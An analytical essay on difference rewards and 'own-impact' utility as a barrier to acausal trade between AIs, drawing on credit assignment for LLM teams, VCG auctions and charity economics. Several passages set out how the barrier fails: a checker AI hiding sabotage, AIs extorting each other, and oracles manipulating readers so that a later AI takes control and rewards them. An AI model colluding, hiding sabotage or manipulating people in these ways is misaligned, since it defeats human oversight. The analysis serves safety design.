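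Wolpert and Tumer chose scores that would make leaving the followers out of the comparison as harmful as possible. When the followers were left out, the system drifted towards its worst result. Wolpert and Tumer then had a program check which agents tended to attend on the same nights and add those agents to each other's comparisons. After this correction at week 500, the system quickly reached its best result.

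### Teams of language models

Researchers now face the same design problem with teams of language models. Several models work on a question together, a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, and the trainer has to decide which of them deserves the credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, only six of which deal with teams. It lists difference rewards among the older methods that researchers have adapted. It also lists SCAR, a 2025 method that uses Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled.

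Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers the same question alone. If the Solver would also have been right alone, the Thinker gets no reward, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced whatever the Thinker wrote. The Solver's reward can't be calculated the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so it combines the pair's result with the Solver's own.

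The gains were modest. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the difference reward beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for the four base models in the main comparison. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, one model rose from 42.5% to 52.5% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also needed extra calls to the checker, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward version the same amount of computation.

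Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to removing a whole agent. A model that normally reads a colleague's plan is in an unusual position when the plan is missing, so the comparison measures the value of having a colleague at all, while they want the value of a particular message. Their method, C3, rewinds the run to the point where the agent wrote its message, substitutes another message from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish. The message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives, which is close to the Aristocrat utility. Rewinding a physical system is difficult or impossible, but a team that communicates in text can be rewound exactly, as long as the record includes everything the agents read.

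Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team five times with each of three methods. The team scored 82.8% on MATH500 with C3, and 74.5% and 69.3% with two established methods that do not use difference rewards. The gain is much larger than the one Li and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and baselines, and neither tested its method against the other's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing an agent shifts the credit for all its possible messages by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The shift matters when a trainer compares credit across agents.

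Messages are harder to rank reliably in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split their reruns in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two and 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the opening message made hardly any difference to the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that C3 needs more computation as the number of messages and the length of the run increase. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) addresses the noise by using the same random draws in the real run and the comparison run, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the agent's choice rather than luck.

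### Paying people for what they add

Unlike these designers, an auctioneer can't choose what the agents want, because bidders arrive with their own goals and may lie about them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism uses the same subtraction to make truthful bidding each bidder's best strategy.

Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ann, $70 to Ben and $40 to Cora. If all three bid honestly, Ann gets the painting and pays $70, the second-highest bid. Her $30 gain equals her contribution to the total value, because the painting produces $100 of value when she gets it and would produce $70 if she were absent and Ben got it. A higher bid wouldn't change what she pays, and a bid below $70 would lose her the painting. If Ben bid $110 to win, he would pay $100 for something worth $70 to him.

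The mechanism also works for more complicated decisions, such as how to divide several items or which public project to build:

1. Each person reports how much every possible outcome is worth to them.
2. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value.
3. Each person pays for the loss they cause to everyone else, which is the most the others could have had without them minus what the others get from the chosen outcome.

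A person's gain is the value of the outcome to them minus their payment, or

gain = (own value + others' value from the chosen outcome) − (others' best total without this person)

The part in the first brackets is the total value, so when everyone is honest each person gains exactly what they add to it. A person's report can't affect the part in the second brackets. It only affects which outcome the organiser picks, and the person wants the outcome that makes the first part as large as possible. An honest report makes the organiser pick that outcome, so they can't gain by lying. This is true even if others lie, because the same argument applies to whatever values they report.

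Wolpert and Tumer point out that someone designing a system of agents doesn't need an auction to make them honest, because the designer can build the difference reward directly into each agent. An auction uses payments to give a similar incentive to participants who already want something else.

The guarantee covers people who act separately. If Ben bids $40 instead of $70, Ann still wins, so he loses nothing, but she pays $40 instead of $70. She could return the favour at the next auction. Both this subtraction and Armstrong's deduct a world without the agent, but only Armstrong's cancels the favours in its game. Stapley's favour is the same in both worlds, so the subtraction removes it. Ben's low bid leaves the real outcome unchanged but makes the world without Ann look worse, which increases her measured contribution. Economists have long known that the mechanism is vulnerable to this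 kind of collusion and to bidders who use false names.

### Clippy and Stapley with a shared goal

The same subtraction makes the robots cooperate and stops Clippy and Stapley from cooperating because the robots share one score, while Armstrong's AIs each have their own. Clippy's p′ and Stapley's s′ are difference rewards for two different teams, one scored by the number of paperclips and the other by the number of staples. Each AI therefore serves its own score by defecting.

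Suppose instead that both AIs value the total number of paperclips and staples, and that each has an own-impact version of this shared goal. The rest of *Acausal trade barriers* can stay as it is. An AI that cooperates makes 10 items and an AI that defects makes 1 (own arithmetic):

| Clippy | Stapley | Total items | Total in the never-on world | Clippy's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 20 | 10 | 10 |
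| cooperates | defects | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| defects | cooperates | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| defects | defects | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Clippy's impact is 10 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever Stapley does, so it cooperates. Stapley does the same, and the world gets 20 items. Neither needs to predict the other. Clippy would cooperate even if it used causal decision theory, because making ten staples is now the most useful thing it can do.

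Clippy counts only what it makes itself under either goal, but making ten staples is worth 0 to it under its old goal and 10 under the shared one. The subtraction therefore blocks deals in which an agent does something it doesn't value in return for something it does value, but not cooperation in which each agent already values what it is doing.

Suppose instead that each AI values the other's item at a fraction w of its own. With plain utility and functional decision theory, mutual cooperation is worth 10 + 10w and mutual defection is worth 1 + w, so the AIs cooperate even if w is zero. With own-impact utility, cooperating is worth 10w and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate only if w is above 0.1 (own arithmetic). A little concern for the other's goal is enough to restore cooperation in this game because an AI produces ten times as much by helping the other as by working for itself.

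This limits how a designer can use the barrier. Suppose she has one AI check another's work for sabotage, and both want as many paperclips as possible. If the sabotage would lead to more paperclips, the checker can increase its own impact by keeping quiet about it. Blocking deals between the two AIs doesn't prevent this, because the checker needs no promise in return.

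## When others' contributions change the value of one's own

In Armstrong's game, an AI that cooperates makes none of its own item, so Clippy's impact from mutual cooperation is 0 no matter how it values paperclips. The game is therefore a poor test of whether the barrier to cooperation depends on additive utility, in which others' contributions don't change the value of one's own.

A third option makes a better test. Suppose each AI can also make 0.9 of its own item and 5 of the other's. If both do this, Clippy gives up a tenth of a paperclip compared with defecting, and there are 5.9 paperclips in the real world and 5 in the never-on world. Whether Clippy wants this partial deal depends on how much utility it gets from n paperclips (own arithmetic):

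| Utility of n paperclips | p′ if both take the partial deal | p′ if both defect | Clippy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 5.9 − 5 = 0.9 | 1 | defects |
| n² | 5.9² − 5² = 9.81 | 1 | takes the deal |
| √n | √5.9 − √5 = 0.19 | 1 | defects |

With plain utility, Clippy would take the deal in all three cases, because it prefers 5.9 paperclips to 1. The subtraction stops it only in the first and third cases.

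### Contributions that are worth more together

Let f be the number of paperclips Clippy makes, g the number Stapley makes, and u(n) the utility of n paperclips. Clippy's impact is u(f + g) − u(g). When u(n) is n², this equals f² + 2fg.

The subtraction removes g², the value Stapley's paperclips would have had on their own. It leaves 2fg, the extra value of having both contributions in the same world. The never-on world has none of this extra value, so Clippy gets credit for all of it. Since 2fg grows with the number of paperclips Stapley makes, Clippy again has a reason to do Stapley favours.

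Clippy would give up making a tenth of a paperclip if Stapley offered just 0.11 paperclips in return. If Stapley offered 5, Clippy would accept even a deal that left it making only a tenth of a paperclip itself. Clippy doesn't need to be sure that Stapley exists either, because a 3% chance makes the partial deal worth 1.08 (own arithmetic). A CDT agent would still refuse, since it treats Stapley's contribution as fixed and does better by making 1 paperclip than 0.9. So once utility is not additive, an FDT agent with p′ no longer has to choose as a CDT agent would.

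A target has the same effect. Suppose Clippy wants at least 5.5 paperclips and doesn't care about the exact number. The partial deal reaches the target and the never-on world doesn't, so the deal is worth 1 and joint defection is worth 0.

It is harder to say how often a real goal would work this way. Many things are worth more together, such as the two halves of a bridge, but usually only if someone can bring them together. *Acausal trade*, Armstrong's 2017 series, gives the example of an agent that wants a large network in which every node knows the name of every other node. A distant agent that builds a second network has not helped, because its nodes don't know the names in the first. Agents could serve this goal by trading only if they could affect each other. The barrier fails in the way described here only if an agent values a distant paperclip more because there are paperclips nearby,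 even though nothing physically connects them. This would be true of an agent with a target for the whole universe but not of one with a target for a single factory.

### Contributions that are worth less together

Diminishing returns are more familiar. The first meal of the day matters more to a hungry person than the fourth, and √n similarly grows by less each time n increases by one. The barrier holds in the square-root case, but it has a side effect.

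Suppose Stapley makes 5 paperclips without wanting anything back, and Clippy makes the 1 it would have made anyway. With plain utility, Clippy is better off, because its utility rises from √1 = 1 to √6 ≈ 2.45. With own-impact utility, it is worse off, because its own paperclip is now worth √6 − √5 ≈ 0.21 instead of 1 (own arithmetic). If its own-impact utility were additive, Clippy would be indifferent to the gift, since its paperclip would be worth 1 either way. With diminishing returns, it wants Stapley to make fewer paperclips, even though it was built to value only paperclips.

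Even so, Clippy wouldn't destroy Stapley's paperclips. If it did, the real world would have 1 paperclip and the never-on world would still have 5, so Clippy's impact would fall from 0.21 to √1 − √5 = −1.24. Clippy gains only if Stapley makes fewer paperclips in the never-on world too, and Clippy can't cause that because it isn't running there.

It may be able to bring this about through its policy, which Stapley predicts in both worlds. Suppose each AI's machinery makes 5 of the other's item as a by-product, and an AI that prevents this makes 0.2 less of its own item. Neither AI has asked for the by-product. If both let the machinery run, each makes 1 of its own item and has an impact of √6 − √5 = 0.21. If both prevent the by-product, each makes 0.8 of its own item, the never-on world has none, and the impact is √0.8 = 0.89. Two AIs that reason alike will therefore both give up some of their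 own output to stop helping each other, and the world will have 0.8 paperclips and 0.8 staples instead of 6 of each (own arithmetic).

So indifference turns into hostility when an agent's contribution is worth less the more others contribute, and what the others contribute depends on the agent's policy. Each AI then holds back because it predicts that the other will too, which is another acausal trade. The barrier prevents the trade in which each AI makes things for the other, but here it creates one in which each accepts a loss to avoid making them.

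### Which goals are easy to trade with

Armstrong asked in *Acausal trade* what makes some agents' goals easier for other agents to serve. He was considering agents with plain utility, but his answers also help show where the barrier matters.

Agents with goals about totals are the easiest to trade with. An agent that wants more staples gains from every staple, no matter who makes it or where. Agents with goals about averages are nearly impossible to trade with, because extra copies of the desired object can make things worse, and it is best if only one agent pursues the goal. Agents whose goals have diminishing returns fall in between. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants many unique, flourishing people. Distant helpers may create people identical to some who already exist, and the agent gives these duplicates less weight.

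This is fairly encouraging for using the change as a barrier to cooperation, because the goals that are easiest to trade with are totals, and for totals the subtraction removes the gains from trade exactly.

Trades that require no sacrifice are a partial exception. In Armstrong's example of an ideal trade, an agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green objects both decide to make green staples. Painting the staples would barely reduce the number the first agent could make. With an additive own-impact utility, that agent would still refuse to paint them if it meant making even slightly fewer staples. If painting didn't reduce its output at all, it would be indifferent, and its choice would depend on how the designer had told it to break ties.

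Armstrong also argues that an agent is vulnerable to extortion only if its utility has a "negative side", meaning that someone can lower it from a distance, without any causal connection. In the game, a plain wish for paperclips has no negative side, because a distant agent can add paperclips but can't remove the ones Clippy has made.

When own-impact utility has diminishing returns, Stapley can threaten Clippy, because Stapley lowers Clippy's utility by making paperclips. For example, Stapley could threaten to make 5 paperclips unless Clippy makes some staples. If complying meant that Clippy made 0.9 paperclips instead of 1, its utility would be √0.9 ≈ 0.95, compared with 0.21 if it refused and Stapley carried out the threat (own arithmetic). Whether Clippy should give in depends on how its decision theory handles threats. A Clippy with plain utility would welcome the 5 extra paperclips.

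### Donors who want to be the one who gives

Economists have studied people with similar preferences because simple models of charity predict less giving than actually occurs. A charity's work is a public good, so people who care about it benefit no matter who pays for it. A donor who cares only about the work can therefore let others pay. But Andreoni and Payne (2013) point out in *Charitable Giving* that most households give something every year, and that the average in the United States is nearly 2% of income. They conclude that donors must want something besides the charity's output.

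Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that donors also enjoy the act of giving, which he called a "warm glow". EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* sets out the three kinds of donor in his model. Let x be what a donor spends on herself, g her gift, and Y the total that the charity receives, including g:

- A pure altruist has the utility function U(x, Y). She cares how much the charity gets, and her gift matters only as a part of Y.
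- A pure warm-glow giver has U(x, g). She cares how much she gives and is indifferent to the total.
- An impure altruist has U(x, g, Y), so her gift counts twice, once as her own and once as part of the total.

When others give more, a pure altruist cuts her gift, a warm-glow giver doesn't change hers, and an impure altruist cuts hers by less than a pure altruist would. Economists call these cuts "crowding out".

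The prediction for pure altruists is most precise when the charity's extra money comes from a tax on the donor herself. Suppose she has $50 and gives $20 to a charity that has no other income. The government then taxes her $6 and gives it to the charity. To keep the division she preferred, $30 for herself and $20 for the charity, she now gives $14, so she cuts her gift by exactly the amount of the tax (own arithmetic). An impure altruist cuts her gift by less, because paying the tax doesn't give her a warm glow.

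Own-impact utility differs from all three. Duncan (2004), in *A theory of impact philanthropy*, describes a donor who wants to personally "make a difference". Her utility can be written as U(x, v(Y) − v(Y − g)), where x is her own consumption, g is her gift, and v(Y) is the good that the charity does with Y dollars in total (this report's formula, not Duncan's). If every dollar does the same amount of good, the difference she makes is proportional to g, and she behaves like a warm-glow giver. If each further dollar does less good, other people's gifts reduce the difference she makes. A warm-glow giver wouldn't mind those gifts, and a pure altruist would welcome them.

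### How donors come into conflict

Duncan concludes that other people's contributions can reduce an impact philanthropist's fulfilment and that cooperation among such donors can reduce total giving. This second result sounds odd, but a small example shows how it can happen. Two donors support a clinic that does √Y of good with Y units of money, and each donor loses 0.25 of utility for every unit she gives. The table shows what each gives if the two give equal amounts (own arithmetic):

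| What the donors want | Each gives without an agreement | Each gives under the best agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic to do good | 2 | 8 |
| To make a difference themselves | 2 | 0.69 |

Without an agreement, both kinds of donor give the same amount. Each treats the other's gift as fixed, so the subtracted term is a constant and doesn't change her best choice. With an agreement, donors who want the clinic to do good each give more on condition that the other does too, but donors who want to make a difference agree to give less. The clinic's income then falls from 4 to 1.37, while each donor's utility rises from 0.09 to 0.17 because the other donor gives less and her own gift makes more difference.

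Human donors would have to meet and bargain to reach such an agreement, but two FDT agents with the same preferences could reach it by predicting each other, as Clippy and Stapley did when they both stopped making their by-products.

Donors can also conflict with the charity. Duncan argues that a charity prefers to spread each gift over many goods, while the donor prefers to target one. Suppose two donors give 2 units each to a charity that runs two schools, and a school that receives Y units does √Y of good. If the charity splits both gifts evenly, each donor makes a difference of 0.83. If each donor funds her own school, she makes a difference of 1.41. Both schools get 2 units in either case, so the pupils gain nothing from the change (own arithmetic). A donor who wants to make a difference needs someone to be in difficulty, and Duncan adds that givers and receivers can become codependent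 because each side benefits from the other.

### Books for children after a fire

Economists usually try to separate these motives by measuring crowding out. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (*Why Do People Give?*, 2017) did this with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had extensive fire damage. The student received $40 or $46 and could give any part of it towards books for the child. A foundation added a fixed amount, and the American Red Cross gave the child the books right after the fire. No one else was giving these children books, so each student knew what the child would get.

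Each student made six decisions, with different amounts from the foundation and different amounts to keep or give. The researchers then picked one decision at random and carried it out. To measure crowding out, they compared decisions in which $6 moved from the student to the foundation's gift:

| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Fall in the student's gift per dollar moved |
|---|---|---|
| from $4 to $10 | from $46 to $40 | $0.94 |
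| from $28 to $34 | from $46 to $40 | $0.77 |

Pure altruists would have cut their gifts by a full dollar. When the foundation gave little, the students' cut was statistically indistinguishable from a dollar. When it gave a lot, they clearly cut their gifts by less. In one decision in eight, students gave everything or nothing, which distorts the estimates. Correcting for this raised the estimated cut to 97 cents when the foundation gave little and 82 cents when it gave a lot.

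We would expect this pattern from impure altruists, because the more books the child already has, the weaker the need for another becomes as a reason to give, and the more the warm glow counts by comparison. The evidence that crowding out declined is not conclusive, though, with a p-value of 0.07. A second comparison, in which the students' own money stayed at $40 while the foundation's gift rose, gave a clearer result. Pure warm-glow givers would not have cut their gifts at all, but the students cut theirs by 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation when it gave little and by about 42 cents when it gave a lot.

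Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also estimated how much weight the students put on each motive, using the utility function

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln Y + β ln g

Here α is the weight on the total for the child and β is the weight on the student's own gift. The estimates were 0.594 for α and 0.021 for β, so the students cared far more about the child's books than about who had paid for them. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, they classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as pure warm-glow givers. They couldn't classify the other seven, who had given all or nothing in most or all of their decisions.

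Earlier experiments had mostly found more warm glow, but they measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others. In one experiment described by Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, Bolton and Katok gave some people $18 to share with a recipient who had $2, and others $15 to share with a recipient who had $5. Gifts fell by 74 cents for each dollar moved from giver to recipient, and they concluded that people are impure altruists. But a single measurement like this is consistent with many motives. A fall of 80 cents, measured when others give $10, could come from a donor whose α is 0.27 and β is 0.01, from one whose α and β are both 0.35, or from one who cares only about warm glow and gives less because the tax has left her poorer.

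The wording of the choice can also matter. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston found either no crowding out or complete crowding out, depending on how they described the tax. People may not give their own contribution one stable weight.

### What the experiments can't separate

None of these experiments was designed to detect the wish to make a difference. In the study of children's books, the foundation's gift was fixed before the student chose. A student who wanted the largest difference between what the child got and what the child would have got without the student's help could therefore have made the same choices as a pure altruist. The two kinds of donor to the clinic gave the same amount without an agreement for the same reason. Some of the 37 "pure altruists" may therefore have wanted to make a difference themselves.

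One could tell the two apart by letting the student choose the size of the foundation's gift. A pure altruist would raise it if she lost nothing by doing so. Someone who wanted to make a difference herself, and who thought the first few books mattered most, would keep it low.

A designer testing an AI would face the same difficulty. If she fixed the partner's output and watched how many paperclips the AI made, she couldn't tell p from p′. To tell them apart, she would need a partner whose output depended on its prediction of what the AI would do, and the AI would have to know about this dependence.

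People's preferences also differ from p′ in how they treat contributions that their own giving triggers. If a donor knows that an employer or a foundation will match a gift, own-impact utility would count the match in full, because it would not have arrived without the gift. In *Impure Impact Giving*, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2021) developed a model in which donors regard their own money and the match as different things. They reported in an earlier version of the paper that their estimates from real donations fitted this model and rejected the existing ones. Human warm glow also seems to level off. Carpenter estimated from a field experiment that, among people who named warm glow as their main motive, each further dollar given added less of it. By contrast, an AI with an additive p′ would value its thousandth paperclip as much as its first.

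The experiments show that some people value their own contribution separately from the result, but they don't predict what a designed agent would do. The pure warm-glow giver suggests a way to repair the barrier.

### Counting the contribution instead of its value

Armstrong's formula subtracts one world's utility from another's. A designer could instead subtract the numbers of paperclips first and apply the utility function to the difference, so that Clippy's utility is u(f) instead of u(f + g) − u(g). With n², the partial deal would then be worth 0.9² = 0.81 and defecting would be worth 1, so Clippy would refuse the deal. With √n, a gift of 5 paperclips would leave the value of making one at 1, so Clippy would have no reason to resent the gift. This works for any utility function that increases with the number of paperclips, because u(f) doesn't depend on Stapley's contribution (own working).

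She would have to subtract the number of paperclips Stapley actually makes rather than an average. Suppose Stapley exists with a probability of one half and would make 5 paperclips, for an average of 2.5. Under the partial deal, Clippy would have either 3.4 more than the average or 1.6 less. The mean of the squares of these figures is 7.06, and Clippy would take the deal merely because it makes the number of paperclips vary more (own arithmetic).

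Even when it works, the repair changes what the agent wants. A designer presumably chooses √n because later paperclips are less useful to her, but u(f) doesn't depend on how many already exist. An AI that used u(f) to value the meals it cooked for a homeless shelter would value its first hundred just as highly on a day when volunteers had already fed everyone. The repair also requires contributions that can be counted separately. If the AI builds half a bridge and its partner builds the other half, u(f) has no sensible value, because half a bridge is useless on its own.

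## Partners who can tell whether the agent was switched on

The barrier also requires that Stapley not know whether Clippy's switch-on event, X, happened. If Stapley could tell that Clippy was never switched on, it would make one staple instead of ten paperclips, since there would be no Clippy to make staples in return.

### How much detection it takes

Suppose that when Clippy is off, Stapley finds out with probability d and makes no paperclips. If Clippy's policy is to cooperate, the real world has 10 paperclips and the never-on world has an expected 10(1 − d). Clippy's impact is therefore

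p′ = 10 − 10(1 − d) = 10d

Defecting is still worth 1, so Clippy cooperates if d is above 0.1 (own arithmetic).

The threshold falls as the partner offers more. A partner that offers 1,000 paperclips for the same ten staples needs to notice Clippy's absence only slightly more than once in a thousand times. So once d is above zero, the designer needs to know what partners might offer, because a large enough offer will still lead Clippy to cooperate.

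An FDT agent with p′ and a CDT agent with plain utility behave differently here, as Armstrong told danieldewey. Stapley can see that Clippy is running but still has to predict what Clippy will do. Clippy's choice doesn't cause Stapley's help, so a CDT agent would defect whatever d was.

Stapley can also mistakenly conclude that Clippy is off. If this happens with probability e, the expected number of paperclips in the real world is 10(1 − e), and Clippy's impact from cooperating falls to 10(d − e). A partner that decides by tossing a coin has d and e both equal to one half, so it gives Clippy no reason to cooperate (own arithmetic).

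A designer might hope that partners would ignore weak evidence. If X fails once in a million times, Stapley should assume that Clippy is on unless it sees very strong evidence that Clippy is off. Stapley does better to make paperclips until it is 90% sure that Clippy is off, which would take evidence about nine million times more likely when Clippy is off than when it is on.

But a partner that knows about p′ has a reason to react to much less. Suppose Stapley withholds the paperclips whenever it sees a sign that appears 20% of the time when Clippy is off and 1% when Clippy is on. Clippy's impact from cooperating is then 10 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 1.9 (own arithmetic), so it cooperates. Stapley gets its ten staples and loses nothing by following this policy.

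If both AIs have own-impact utility, they cooperate only if each can tell whether the other was turned on. Suppose only Stapley can tell. Clippy would like a deal, but because it can't tell, it would make the same ten staples even if Stapley had never been turned on. Those staples add nothing to Stapley's impact, so Stapley defects.

One comment on *Acausal trade barriers* suggests that a designer might be able to turn some acausal trades on and others off. She could do this by letting one AI see whether another is running and hiding this from a third. She can't control what outsiders detect in the same way, because they may find out by methods she hasn't thought of.

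### Deals about the never-on world

A partner that can recognise the never-on world can offer to destroy paperclips there instead of offering Clippy paperclips. Each one destroyed would raise p′ by as much as each one provided.

Suppose the world already contains 100 paperclips that Clippy had nothing to do with. Clippy can refuse all deals and make one paperclip, or it can make ten staples for a partner with one of the following policies (own arithmetic):

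| What the partner does in return | Paperclips in the real world | Paperclips in the never-on world | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Clippy refuses | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| Makes 10 paperclips in both worlds | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Makes 10 only if Clippy is on | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Destroys all 100 only if Clippy is off | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Destroys all 100 in both worlds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clippy's favourite partner is the one that would destroy every paperclip if X failed, and this is also the partner Clippy has to give the least. Stapley gives up a staple every time it makes ten paperclips. If destroying the stock would take 100 staples but X fails once in a million times, Stapley gives up an average of 0.0001 staples by promising to do it. Clippy gives up a paperclip to arrange this destruction, which an AI with plain utility would give up a little to prevent.

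If X does fail, Stapley has nothing to gain by keeping its promise, because Clippy isn't there to make staples in return. A CDT partner would therefore leave the paperclips alone unless it had bound itself beforehand. An FDT partner could be expected to follow through, because its policy of doing so gets it staples in the real world. Withholding a gift doesn't require this commitment, because a partner that finds nobody to trade with is better off keeping its effort for itself.

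Stapley could also threaten to make 100 paperclips in the never-on world unless Clippy's policy is to hand over ten staples. Refusing would give Clippy an impact of 1 − 100 = −99, and complying would give it 0 (own arithmetic). So once partners can detect X, an agent with own-impact utility can be extorted even if its utility is additive.

Transfuturist, the commenter who doubted that X avoids the problem of identity, also objected to treating an agent's non-existence as having zero or infinitely negative utility. His example was the hero of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, who doesn't want his parents tortured whether or not he is alive, and accepts a higher risk of death to prevent it. Transfuturist thought that a well-designed AI should care in the same way about worlds where it doesn't exist.

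Armstrong replied that his set-up avoids the problem because the comparison is with a world where the agent was never created. This answers Transfuturist's example, since a Harry with own-impact utility would still protect his parents after his death, as their safety would be part of his impact. But the wider worry remains, because this Harry would prefer his parents to suffer in the world where he had never been born, so that he would have made more difference to them.

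### The next universe and the next room

Armstrong noted in 2019 that the barrier prevents cooperation with a copy of the agent in another universe, but not with a copy in the next room that the agent will meet after both have decided. He proposed calling a trade "fully" acausal if the agents' futures never interact.

The later meeting matters because it lets a partner put off part of its side of the deal until it knows whether the agent was switched on. Suppose Clippy and Stapley decide at noon, in adjoining rooms, and the door between them opens at one o'clock. Stapley makes ten paperclips at noon and puts them in a box. When the door opens, it keeps the paperclips if it finds Clippy next door and melts them down for staples if the room is empty. Clippy's impact from cooperating is then 10, even though Stapley didn't know at noon whether Clippy was there.

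If Stapley couldn't undo its work, the meeting wouldn't help, and the impact would be 0. If it could melt down only two of the ten, the impact would be 2, which is still better than 1 (own arithmetic).

Even a very distant partner may be able to get around the barrier. An AI ten light years from Clippy could make its decision now, wait to learn whether X happened, and then carry out its side of the deal. The barrier is secure only against partners that never learn whether X happened, or that learn it too late to change anything Clippy cares about. It therefore works for a designer who worries about AIs in other universes, but probably not for one who worries about two AIs in the same data centre.

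Daniel Kokotajlo commented that he preferred the term "pre-causal acausal trade" for the next-room case. The underlying phenomenon seemed to him exactly the same in both cases, with only the circumstances different, though he called this a minor quibble about terms. He is right about how the two agents reason at noon. But whether the barrier works depends on the circumstances, and it was never meant to change that reasoning.

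### Two oracles and a later AI

Armstrong's own oracle design turned out to have this weakness. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when an erasure hides its answer, so a single oracle has no motive to manipulate its readers. But two oracles with separate erasures can give each other a motive to do so.

Suppose the first oracle's answer is erased. That oracle is waiting for its reward, and people will almost certainly still read the second oracle's answer. If that answer leads them to build a powerful AI, the AI could give the first oracle the highest possible reward, for example by taking control of whatever the oracle was asked to predict and making the prediction come true. When the second oracle's answer is erased, the first can do the same for it. Neither gives up anything it values by helping, because each cares only about worlds where its own answer is erased, and those are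 the worlds where the other oracle helps it.

The deal can be worth joining even if it will probably fail. Suppose an honest oracle can expect 80% of the maximum reward, and taking part lowers this to 79% if no such AI appears. Taking part raises its expected reward if the chance of the AI appearing in time is above about one in twenty (own arithmetic).

Subtracting the reward the oracle would have got if it had never been turned on doesn't prevent this. The later AI will most likely be able to see what the oracles did, so it can reward only those that took part. In the earlier game, this means d is close to 1. Armstrong concluded that this isn't true acausal trade and that his method therefore doesn't apply. He added that whether superrational oracles behave this way depends on their decision theories, incentives and the security around them.

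A single erasure shared by all the oracles would remove the opportunity. Whenever one oracle was due a reward, nobody would be reading the others' answers, so the others couldn't help it. Building only one oracle might also remove the opportunity, but both measures rely on the oracle being sure that there are no others elsewhere. If it suspects there are, it can still help them through an AI that looks for oracles and rewards those that would have done the same.

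Armstrong analysed another version in which the oracles form a chain. Suppose a dangerous AI will appear tomorrow, and an oracle is predicting something two days ahead. The AI could reward the oracle for an answer that brought the AI's creation forward. A second oracle that started a day earlier could then make the same bargain with the AI that now arrives sooner, and so on back in time.

If the chain can only bring forward an AI that was coming anyway, it can't start unless such an AI is coming. It also breaks if everyone agrees on a date that no oracle's prediction period may cross. Short prediction periods help too, because the AI would have to gain control of the outcome within minutes. Armstrong later proposed a different decision rule for the deal between oracles.

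### Agents that might be in a simulation

A partner in a separate universe can't observe Clippy's switch-on event, but it can simulate Clippy and observe the event in the simulation. Armstrong described this loophole in 2017, in a follow-up to his work on the barrier.

If Clippy is in a simulation, X happened inside it, and the people or AIs running the simulation can see whether X happened. Anything they do for Clippy because it is running counts towards its impact, so Clippy has a reason to serve them. Armstrong didn't think this was a problem in itself, since an agent in a simulation really is dealing with its simulators. It becomes a problem when Clippy doesn't know whether it is in a simulation.

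Suppose Stapley lives in another universe and wants more staples in Clippy's universe. It runs simulations of AIs in Clippy's position and makes 10 paperclips for each simulated Clippy that makes 10 staples. The real Clippy sees the same things the simulated ones see. If it assigns probability t to being in a simulation, cooperating is worth 10t paperclips and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates when t is above 0.1 (own arithmetic). The real Clippy then makes staples too, so the two trade even though Stapley has no contact with Clippy's universe.

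The threshold is the same as for detection because t and d are both the probability that the partner's help depends on Clippy being on. Stapley can raise t by running more simulations. If Clippy considers itself equally likely to be any of the copies, one simulation makes t 0.5 and nine make it 0.9, but Stapley has to reward each simulated Clippy that cooperates.

A designer who gave up on p′ and built an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would still have to close the same loophole. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a forum post and discussion, Tom Davidson points out that CDT agents can take part in this kind of trade. A CDT agent that may be in a simulation knows that its act may cause its simulators to reward it, and it takes such effects into account when it chooses.

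### Making unrealistic worlds count for less

Armstrong warned that any remedy has to make the agent act as if it weren't in a simulation, and that this causes a real loss if the agent is in one.

Armstrong first considered tying the agent's goal to physics. The agent would value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for trillions of years and limits how fast information can travel. A crude simulation wouldn't qualify, but he was content to let a sufficiently detailed one count, because it would be indistinguishable from the real world and the people in it would matter morally.

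An agent with this goal would treat every miracle as a mistake. If a voice came from every electron in the universe, the agent would attribute it to an unlikely quantum fluke, because nothing it did would matter if the voice were real. Armstrong didn't want an agent that would be so incompetent in an unusual world.

His second version multiplies the agent's utility, U, by a realism factor, r(w), where w is the world the agent is in. The factor is about 1 for plausible worlds and much lower, but not zero, for miraculous worlds and obvious simulations. It affects the agent's choices only while the agent is unsure which kind of world it is in. An agent convinced it is in a simulation can still function normally, because multiplying the value of every option by the same small number doesn't change their order.

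Suppose Clippy thinks there is a 50% chance it is in a simulation, where r is 0.01. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05. Defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 if the world is real plus 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 if it isn't, or 0.505 in total, so Clippy refuses the deal. Armstrong notes that as long as the agent's actions can't change r(w), applying the factor is equivalent to changing the agent's prior probabilities. Here Clippy behaves as if the chance of being in a simulation were about 1% instead of 50% (own arithmetic).

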